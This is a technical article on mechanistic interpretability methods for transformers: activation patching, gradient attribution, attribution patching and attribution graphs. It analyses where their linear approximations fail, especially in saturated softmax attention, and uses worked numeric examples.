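# Linear approximation errors shared by gradient attribution, attribution patching and attribution graphs

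## Transformers, activation patching and linear approximation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Much of their work on language models is localization, which means finding the internal components that drive a particular output. A component can be an attention head, a single neuron, or the model's whole internal state at one word of the prompt. The most direct test is to change one component, rerun the model and see how the output changes, but a large model has far too many components to test each one this way. Researchers therefore rely on estimates that treat the model as linear near one input. Gradient attribution and attribution patching do this with derivatives of the output. Attribution graphs hold some of the model's nonlinear parts constant and map the linear effects between its internal features.

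If two of these methods both give an attention head a score close to zero, that is good evidence that the head doesn't matter, provided the methods tend to fail on different heads. But both replace the same nonlinear steps with linear approximations, so both could miss a head that acts mainly through one of those steps. Such misses do happen, at least for one method at a time. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found a head (number 11 in layer 4) that ranks 7th by the direct test but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Whether another linear method would have caught the mistake depends on which step inside the model caused it.

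### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

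$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{embedding}} + \sum(\text{attention head outputs}) + \sum(\text{MLP outputs})$$

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A larger logit means a more probable next token. The final vector is a sum of the components' outputs and the matrix is linear, so if we ignore the last normalization step, we can calculate how much each component adds directly to a logit. Indirect effects, where a component changes what later layers compute, are harder to calculate.

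Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head does two separable things. The query–key part settles where the head looks. At the current position $i$ the head computes a query vector $q_i$, at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector $k_j$, and from their dot product a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

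$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one position means less for the others. With two positions, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 8 and 0 give 0.9997 and 0.0003.

The output–value part determines what the head copies. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and sums the results, weighted by attention: $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. This operation would be linear if the weights $A_{ij}$ were fixed. Elhage and colleagues used this in a thought experiment where the model runs once to store every attention pattern, then runs again with the stored patterns in place of new ones. In the one-layer models they were analysing, which had attention but no MLPs or normalization,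 the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Attribution graphs also handle attention by reusing stored patterns.

A normalization layer before each attention and MLP layer keeps that layer's input at a steady scale. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned scale factors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that LayerNorm is equivalent to a matrix multiplication plus a constant if $\sigma$ is treated as a constant. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so a component that writes something large into the residual stream also raises the divisor and shrinks what later layers read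 from every other component.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward network) works on each position separately. One matrix reads from the residual stream, a nonlinear activation function such as GELU is applied to each resulting number, and a second matrix writes the result back. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative inputs to nearly zero, with a smooth curve in between.

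The nonlinear operations in a transformer are the product of queries and keys, the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, the division in normalization, and the MLP's activation function. Everything else is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

### Activation patching

The direct test of a component is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different right answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt, answer "Paris") and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt, answer "Rome"). The procedure takes three runs of the model:

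1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations, that is, the values every component takes.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes as usual.

If the third run's output moves toward "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method has hardly changed since. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes the same two prompts and three passes.

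Researchers measure the shift with a metric, a single quantity computed from the output. A common one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Suppose it is −3 in the corrupted run, +3 in the clean run and −1.5 in the patched run. The patching effect is then 1.5, or a quarter of the gap between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most, partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. By their account, probability is not, since a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. A strongly curved metric also adds error to linear estimates, even where the rest of the model is close to linear.

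Activation patching takes a lot of compute because step 3 needs a separate forward pass for every component, while steps 1 and 2 happen only once per pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that a gradient-based approximation would be about 30,000 times faster in this case, because it covers all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. Patching individual neurons would take far more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on one 1,024-token prompt. A reliable figure also needs an average over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies the number of passes again.

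Patching can also insert corrupted values into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean values into a corrupted run denoising. They stress that denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, whereas noising shows which are necessary to keep it. In their made-up example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" corrupted.

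### Linear approximation

Write $M(a)$ for the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ for the change that a patch makes to that activation. Activation patching measures $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$ by running the model. Taylor's theorem writes the same quantity, for a smooth function, in terms of derivatives at the starting point:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = M'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

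A first-order estimate keeps only the first term, so it follows the tangent line at $a$ for a distance $\delta$. When activations are vectors, as they usually are, this term is the dot product of the gradient with the change. The residual error is the true patching effect minus the estimate. Its leading term is half the curvature $M''$ times the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error as long as that term dominates.

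If an attention head divides its attention between two positions and the metric is the weight on the first, the metric equals $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped function of $z$, the first score minus the second. At $z=0$ the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. For a patch that raises $z$ from 0 to 0.4, the tangent at $z=0$ gives an increase of 0.100, and the true increase is 0.099.

When $z$ starts at 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. A patch that takes $z$ to −2 cuts the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. The tangent predicts a fall of 0.02, about 45 times too small. Adding the curvature term raises the predicted fall to only about 0.10, because both derivatives describe the flat stretch around the starting point and the patch moves $z$ far beyond it.

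The direction of patching also matters. For the same change in reverse, from −2 to 6, the tangent predicts a rise of 0.84, and the true rise is 0.88. This close match is partly luck, since the same tangent extended to $z=14$ would predict an impossible attention weight of 1.8, but it shows how much the error depends on where one takes the derivative. Kramár and colleagues take the derivative on the clean prompt and Nanda mostly takes it on the corrupted one, so their estimates can fail on different components even though they use the same formula.

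The size of the change matters just as much. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, tangent estimates came close to activation patching for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but were poor for the whole residual stream at a position and for the first MLP layer. He argues that, because of normalization, whether a change is small depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream.

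### The recurring test tasks

Most measurements of these errors come from three simple tasks that date from 2022 and 2023. Zhang and Wang still used them in 2026, on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

In **indirect object identification (IOI)**, the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The usual metric is the logit of that name minus the logit of the repeated one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small and traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads.

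**Greater-Than.** In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 would sensibly complete. Their metric is the total probability of the valid years minus the total probability of the invalid ones. Their contrast prompt changes the starting year to one ending in 01.

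In factual completion tasks, the model has to supply a fact, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. Later work often swaps in a different token instead.

### What activation patching leaves open

Activation patching measures how a metric changes when one activation is replaced with another value. Linear estimates approximate this change, so activation patching serves as their reference. The measured change is exact, but it holds only for one replacement, one pair of prompts and one metric.

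Changing any of these also changes the reference. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with random noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in another subject. A patch that only damages the model can also raise the logit difference. In IOI with mirrored prompts, the logit difference runs from $-x$ in the corrupted run to $+x$ in the clean run. Nanda points out that a patch that wiped out all the logits would therefore appear to restore half of the behaviour, because it would bring the difference to zero.

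Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that encode that the answer should be a country. Replacing components one at a time also doesn't show their joint effect, which is a problem when a model has backup heads that take over once the main ones fail.

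Even a clear patching result may fit more than one mechanism. When Nanda patched the residual stream position by position in IOI, the decisive information was at the second mention of the repeated name in the early layers and moved to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8. The model might detect at the earlier position that the name is a repeat and pass that result forward, or it might pass the name itself forward and make the comparison at the end. Both mechanisms would produce the same patching results, so it took other experiments to establish that GPT-2 small uses the first.

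## What gradient attribution, attribution patching and attribution graphs compute

All three linear methods multiply an activation, or a change in one, by a derivative taken at a single input. They differ in what they compare that input with and in which parts of the model they let vary with the activation.

### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution needs only one prompt. It follows the tangent of the metric from the component's current activation $a$ down to zero:

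$$M(a) - M(0) \approx a \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The right-hand side multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the gradient and sums the products. When the component is the input embedding, researchers call this score gradient times input. The score estimates how much the metric would fall if the activation were set to zero, and it is exact when the metric is a linear function of that activation plus a constant.

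Nanda applies the same formula to individual attention weights and calls this attention attribution. Heads often put a lot of weight on tokens that are irrelevant to the answer. Those weights have small gradients, so their scores are low and the connections that matter stand out. The technique works on any text because it doesn't need a contrast prompt, but it also can't cancel out the effects that two contrasting prompts would share. In the IOI task, the scores may therefore also reflect heads that only help determine that the next word should be a name.

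Zero is also a questionable reference value, because a component may never output zero on real text. Kramár and colleagues exclude such values from their definition of a component's contribution and use only values from actual prompts. (Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along the way to the reference value.)

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching compares the activation with its value on a contrast prompt instead of with zero. If $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the activation on the prompt where we take the derivative, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the other prompt, the score is

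$$(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{orig}})$$

Suppose a head's output has two entries, the patch changes them by +0.5 and −1, and the corresponding gradients are 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.2. Setting $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero gives the gradient attribution score with the sign reversed, because attribution patching predicts a change and gradient attribution predicts a decrease.

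Three passes supply everything the formula needs, for all components at once:

1. Run the contrast prompt forward and store every activation.
2. Run the original prompt forward and store every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the original prompt and store the gradient for every activation.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient for the layer's output by the layer's derivative to get the gradient for the layer's input. By the time it reaches the embeddings, it has computed the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. After the two forward passes and one backward pass, each component's score takes one subtraction and one dot product. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Dividing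 the 120,000 patching runs for GPT-2 XL by four gives his 30,000-fold speed-up.

The scores are additive within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers counts some effects twice, because the score of a head in layer 7 already includes the part of its effect that passes through layer 8. The scores also leave out interactions between components, since each derivative measures the effect of changing one component in an otherwise unpatched run.

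Kramár and colleagues average over many pairs of prompts, taking the absolute value of each score first so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. They then rank the components by average score and check them with activation patching, starting from the top. Both they and Nanda worry much more about underestimates than overestimates, because a component that ranks far too low never gets checked, while one that ranks too high only wastes one run.

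### Scoring edges

A component can affect the metric by many routes, and researchers who want to map a circuit need to know which later components use its output. Nanda's edge version scores each pair of an earlier component $s$ and a later component $t$:

$$(\text{out}_s^{\text{patch}} - \text{out}_s^{\text{orig}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}_t} M$$

The gradient here is with respect to a copy of the residual stream that only $t$ reads. The residual stream is a sum, so a change in the output of $s$ changes that copy by the same vector. The output differences come from the same two forward passes as before, and the gradients come from the same backward pass, so scoring all the pairs is essentially one large matrix multiplication.

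On IOI in GPT-2 small, most pairwise scores between heads were close to zero, and the largest included some known connections. For example, head 0 of layer 3, which detects repeated words, affects the values that head 6 of layer 8 reads. That head in turn affects the queries of the later heads that copy the answer.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, find circuits by scoring every edge and keeping the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. They compared the resulting circuits with ones that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, their algorithm recovered these better than ACDC, a slower method that patches edges and removes the unimportant ones. They also point out that the scores carry no information when the metric is the KL divergence, which ACDC recommends. The KL divergence measures how far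 the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every edge's score.

### Where Nanda expected the tangent to work

Nanda expects the accuracy of attribution patching to depend mostly on whether the patch moves a nonlinear step into or out of saturation, and on whether the behaviour depends on several pieces of information at once.

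Attribution patching underestimates the effect of a patch that starts in saturation, as with the attention weight of 0.998 in the earlier example. It tends to overestimate the effect when the patch ends in saturation, but Nanda considers these overestimates acceptable in a method for generating hypotheses.

A head's attention can depend on several pieces of information at once. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a head that copies "Mary" to the output attends to "Mary" only if its query encodes that "John" is the repeated name and a key encodes that "Mary" is at that position. If both prompts keep the names in the same places, only the query information differs, and the linear approximation can capture its effect. If the contrast prompt uses other names, the query and key must change together, and a score for a single component cannot represent this joint change.

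Nanda's defence of attribution patching, that it mostly fails where activation patching fails too, holds for the query and key but not for saturation. Patching the query or key alone has little effect even if you rerun the model. Under saturation, activation patching shows the effect and only the linear approximation misses it.

He also offers more specific guesses, which he calls speculation based on limited evidence. He expects good estimates near the end of a circuit, for heads that mainly move information, and for moderate changes such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. He expects poor estimates where a few MLPs matter a lot, where many layers build on each other, and for patches to the embedding, since tokens are discrete and the space between two embeddings may mean nothing. He had also expected estimates for residual stream patches near the last layer to be almost perfect,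 because so little computation follows them, but they were poor, which he blames on the final normalization.

### Building an attribution graph

Attribution patching scores the model's existing parts, such as single neurons, which are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first rewrote the model so that they could trace a computation through parts that people can understand.

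**The transcoder.** A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

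$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The cross-layer design keeps graphs small because many models amplify the same information over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace the separate features for each layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

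The reconstruction is far from perfect. On an 18-layer research model, the best transcoder in place of the MLPs gave the same top next token as the original in about half of cases. (These were tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

**The local replacement model.** To study one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore patch up the difference:

1. Put the transcoder's output in place of each MLP's output.
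2. At every layer and position, add an error term, the exact difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction on this prompt.
3. Hold all attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values they had when the original model ran the prompt.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms would restore the output even if it were bad. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

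**Nodes and edges.** The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the rewritten model explains them. An edge measures the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$. For a source feature with activation $a_s$, its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

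where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ uses for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of one residual-stream vector with respect to another. The triangle marks the stop-gradients: the backward pass treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. The only routes left run along the residual stream or through the output–value matrices of attention heads. Apart from the constant normalization factors, $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a sum over all such routes. Each route contributes a product with one factor per layer, either the identity or an attention weight times a head's $W_{OV}$.

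For example, suppose a source feature has activation 4 at an earlier token, and a single head connects the two positions with attention weight 0.5. If the source's decoder vector, after multiplication by $W_{OV}$, has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector, then $w = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and the edge weight is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$.

Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its pre-activation $u_t$, the value before the threshold:

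$$u_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t} + b_t$$

The constant $b_t$ collects biases and other terms that don't depend on the input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) states this constant explicitly. The threshold is the only nonlinear step left in the model.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of Qwen-3 models, spells out how to compute this in practice.

The edges into each target come from a backward pass that starts at the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream at that point. Each source's edge is the dot product of the gradient at the source's position with what the source adds there: an embedding, an error term, or a feature's decoder vector times its activation. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so a full graph needs one pass per target. Attribution patching needs only one pass in total because all its scores are for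 the same metric. To limit computation, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from at most 7,500 features per prompt, which takes seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two on one with 14 billion.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. It then calculates each node's influence on the output by multiplying along every path and summing over paths of all lengths. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, this sum is

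$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a logit has incoming edges of 3 from feature B and −1 from feature C. The algorithm drops the signs and rescales the edges to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If feature A supplies half of B's input and none of C's, its influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Without the signs, influence measures how much a node is involved, but not whether it raises or lowers the logit. Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. These thresholds, both chosen by hand, typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

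In the introductory example of an attribution graph, the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features for saying its word's first letter and ends at the final logit.

### Why Ameisen and colleagues made the graph linear

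In a linear model, each input's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the output. When inputs multiply each other, there is no single right way to divide the credit. For example, if a head attends to a token with weight 0.5 and the token's value is 4, the head outputs 2. Gradient times input credits the weight with 2 and the value with 2, which adds up to twice the output. For RMSNorm, the credits add up to zero because scaling the whole input up or down leaves the output unchanged, if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Holding the attention weight and the RMSNorm denominator constant gives all the credit to the value or to the vector being normalized, and the credits then add up to exactly the output.

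This is what Ameisen and colleagues mean when they say that linearity makes attribution well-defined. It also separates the question of what the model does given where its heads attend from the question of why they attend there, as in the stored-pattern thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues. An attribution graph answers only the first question. The transcoder handles the MLPs differently, with features that compute the MLP's output directly, so an edge never has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear function.

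*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used most of this method with single-layer transcoders. It treated each normalization layer as multiplication by a constant, estimated from the ratio of the vector's lengths before and after normalization.

### Linearized, frozen or replaced

The edge weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an activation times a derivative, so it is gradient attribution inside the local replacement model. What separates attribution graphs from the other two methods is how they treat the model's nonlinear steps:

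| Step | Gradient attribution | Attribution patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | linearized | linearized | frozen |
| Normalization denominator | linearized | linearized | frozen |
| MLP nonlinearity | linearized | linearized | replaced by transcoder features plus a constant error term |
| Value path | exact for a fixed pattern | exact for a fixed pattern | exact, since the pattern is fixed |

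A linearized step responds to a change along its tangent, while a frozen step doesn't respond. Standard attribution patching freezes neither attention nor normalization. Kramár and colleagues describe it as taking a linear approximation to the entire rest of the model. Nanda mentions freezing either one as an option, and his edge version holds the normalization factor fixed. Relevance patching, a later variant, changes the backward pass more systematically. The standard methods share only the assumption that one input provides enough information about the model's behaviour nearby, and their errors can differ in size and even in sign.

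For example, suppose a head attends to two positions and the metric is the head's output. At the first position, a component with activation 2 supplies the whole value, which is 2, and also raises the attention score. The value at the second position is −1. We want to know how much the metric falls if we set the component to zero.

| Attention weight on the first position | True fall | Pattern frozen | Pattern linearized |
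|---|---|---|---|
| goes from 0.73 to 0.27 | 1.92 | 1.46 | 2.64 |
| goes from 0.998 to 0.12 | 2.87 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

Both estimates include the same value path, which is 2 times the original attention weight. The linearized estimate also includes the tangent of the attention pattern. In the first row, that tangent is so steep that the linearized estimate is too high, while the estimate with frozen attention is too low. A researcher who compared the two would notice a problem. In the second row, the pattern is saturated at the starting point, so its tangent is almost flat and linearizing it is nearly the same as freezing it. The two estimates agree to within 3%, but both miss almost 30% of the effect.

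### How widely researchers use the frozen Jacobian

The method for building attribution graphs has spread quickly, partly because the tools are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* describes using existing transcoders to build graphs for Google's Gemma models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and computing graphs with the same stop-gradients.

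Several groups have applied the method beyond text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, apply it to Gemma-3-4B with images in the prompt and freeze normalization, the attention softmax and the transcoders' ReLUs. Mazur and colleagues apply it to image generators such as FLUX.1. They freeze only the denominator of the normalization and let the mean vary, since it is a linear function of the input. Each of their graphs takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one H100. Related transcoder circuits appear in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

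Other papers also study language models, but for different purposes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a model's graphs before and after an edit to one of its stored facts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of a model's written reasoning to check whether the text reflects the computation that produced it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replace the output logit as the graph's target with the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the logit's graph changed the predicted token in 92% to 100% of cases and hardly moved the probe's score. This is decent evidence that a graph finds features that matter for its own target. It doesn't test whether the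 edge weights are right, which requires more detailed interventions.

Some attribution graphs replace the frozen Jacobian with relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backward through nonlinear steps. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses it to study what changes when a base model becomes a reasoning model. The paper's features represent only that difference, so the base model's MLPs remain between the features and the edges have to pass through them.

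## Softmax attention: why gradients vanish where attention is saturated

A query or key vector affects the output only through its head's attention weights, so the effect of patching either one passes through the softmax. The gradient through the softmax can be close to zero either because attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position, or because several positions carry the same information, so it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. Rerunning the model with the patch applied measures the effect that the gradient misses in a saturated head, but it can also miss the effect of shared information.

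### One key moves attention along a sigmoid

Take one head at one position in the prompt, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and attention weights $A_1, \dots, A_n$. Suppose a patch changes only the key at position $t$. The other scores stay the same, so their exponentials add up to a constant $R$, and the weight on position $t$ is

$$A_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + R} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = s_t - \ln R$$

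Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax is then a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from the earlier example. Its input $z$ is the score relative to the other positions' scores, which with only two positions is the difference between the two scores. The score is a dot product and therefore linear in the key, so all the curvature comes from the sigmoid.

The slope of the sigmoid is $A_t(1-A_t)$, so the attention weight is enough to calculate it. At a weight of 0.9 the slope is 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Nanda's guess that the tangent works for moderate changes holds here. For an attention weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the tangent predicts a rise of 0.36 instead of 0.40. The tangent works as badly for very small weights as for very large ones. For a small weight $A$ to reach one half, the score has to rise by about $\ln(1/A)$, which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025, and the slope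 at the start predicts almost none of the resulting increase in the weight.

In the earlier example, the advantage falls from 6 to −2 and the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. Suppose the value is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so the head's output equals this weight, and let the output be the metric. The table compares several estimates of the change in the metric for this patch and for a second patch that lowers the advantage from 6 to −6.

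| Estimate | Advantage 6 to −2 | Advantage 6 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Tangent at the starting point | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Tangent at the end point | −0.84 | −0.03 |
| Tangent halfway | −0.84 | −3.00 |
| Frozen attention pattern | 0 | 0 |

The three tangent estimates differ only in their base point, the input where we take the derivative. In the first column, swapping the two prompts makes the backward pass run where attention is less extreme, which reduces the error from 98% of the effect to 4%.

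Swapping the prompts doesn't help in the second column, because attention is saturated at both ends. Both tangents are about 34 times too small, so running attribution patching in both directions would give the same wrong answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes the gradient halfway between the two activations. This cancels the curvature term, so for small changes the error shrinks with the cube of the change instead of its square. But for the patch from 6 to −6, the halfway gradient predicts that the attention weight will fall by 3, when it can't fall by more than 1. Each component also has its own halfway point, so the method needs a separate run for each component and loses the speed advantage of attribution patching.

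If the attention pattern is frozen, the predicted effect of patching a query or key is always 0. In a saturated head, this is close to the tangent's prediction of −0.02, so freezing and linearizing again give nearly the same wrong answer.

### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens in real models. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position as separate components. One test used two prompts that each contain a city and leave its country to be filled in, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the other. They ranked the attention components of the open model Pythia-12B by their true patching effect and by the attribution patching estimate.

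Many components with large effects, especially queries and keys, were far too low in the second ranking. Patching them often changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect if the gradient had come from a flat part of the softmax. A large change in attention doesn't prove that saturation caused the low rankings, though. Better evidence is that computing the softmax exactly moved most of these components up to about the right rank.

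Kramár and colleagues compared ranks and did not examine how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, so their experiment gives little information about the size of the errors. They also took derivatives on the clean prompt, which probably made saturation worse, since a head that works well on that prompt may put nearly all its attention on one token.

### Recomputing the softmax

Their remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use a linear approximation only for what comes after them. If $g_j$ is the derivative of the metric with respect to the weight $A_j$, the corrected score for a query is

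$$\sum_j (A_j^{\text{patch}} - A_j)\, g_j$$

To get $A^{\text{patch}}$, they combine the query from the contrast prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and apply the softmax. The two forward passes already provide these queries and keys, so the correction for all queries takes about as much compute as the attention step of one forward pass. The same formula works for a patched key. In the example, the weight on the first position changes by 0.119 − 0.998, and the metric's derivative is 1 with respect to that weight and 0 with respect to the other. The corrected score is therefore −0.88, which is exact because the metric is linear in the attention weights.

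Keys take more work because every later position in the prompt reads them. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the obvious method recomputes up to $T$ attention patterns for each of $T$ keys, and each pattern has up to $T$ weights. The number of operations therefore grows with $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that when one key changes, the weights on all the other positions keep their proportions. They get the new weight $A_t$ from the sigmoid and scale the others to fit. At each position that reads the key, the corrected score is then

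$$\frac{\Delta A_t}{1-A_t}\,(g_t - \bar{g}), \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_k A_k g_k$$

Here $\Delta A_t$ is the exact change in the weight and $\bar{g}$ is the attention-weighted average of the derivatives. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

Scoring edges takes much more computation, because each earlier component changes a query or key by a different amount and so needs its own recomputed softmax. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the formulas in the paper imply about 50 times as many multiplications for edges into queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar correction for edges into MLPs, whose activation functions have flat regions too.

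Their full method, AtP\*, combines the recomputed softmax with a second change to handle effects that cancel each other out. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the recomputed softmax alone for attention components, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. In one test of such averages, a version of indirect object identification (IOI) with 120 prompt pairs built from six names, attribution patching still did well, especially with the recomputed softmax. AtP\* is still used as a baseline, for example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

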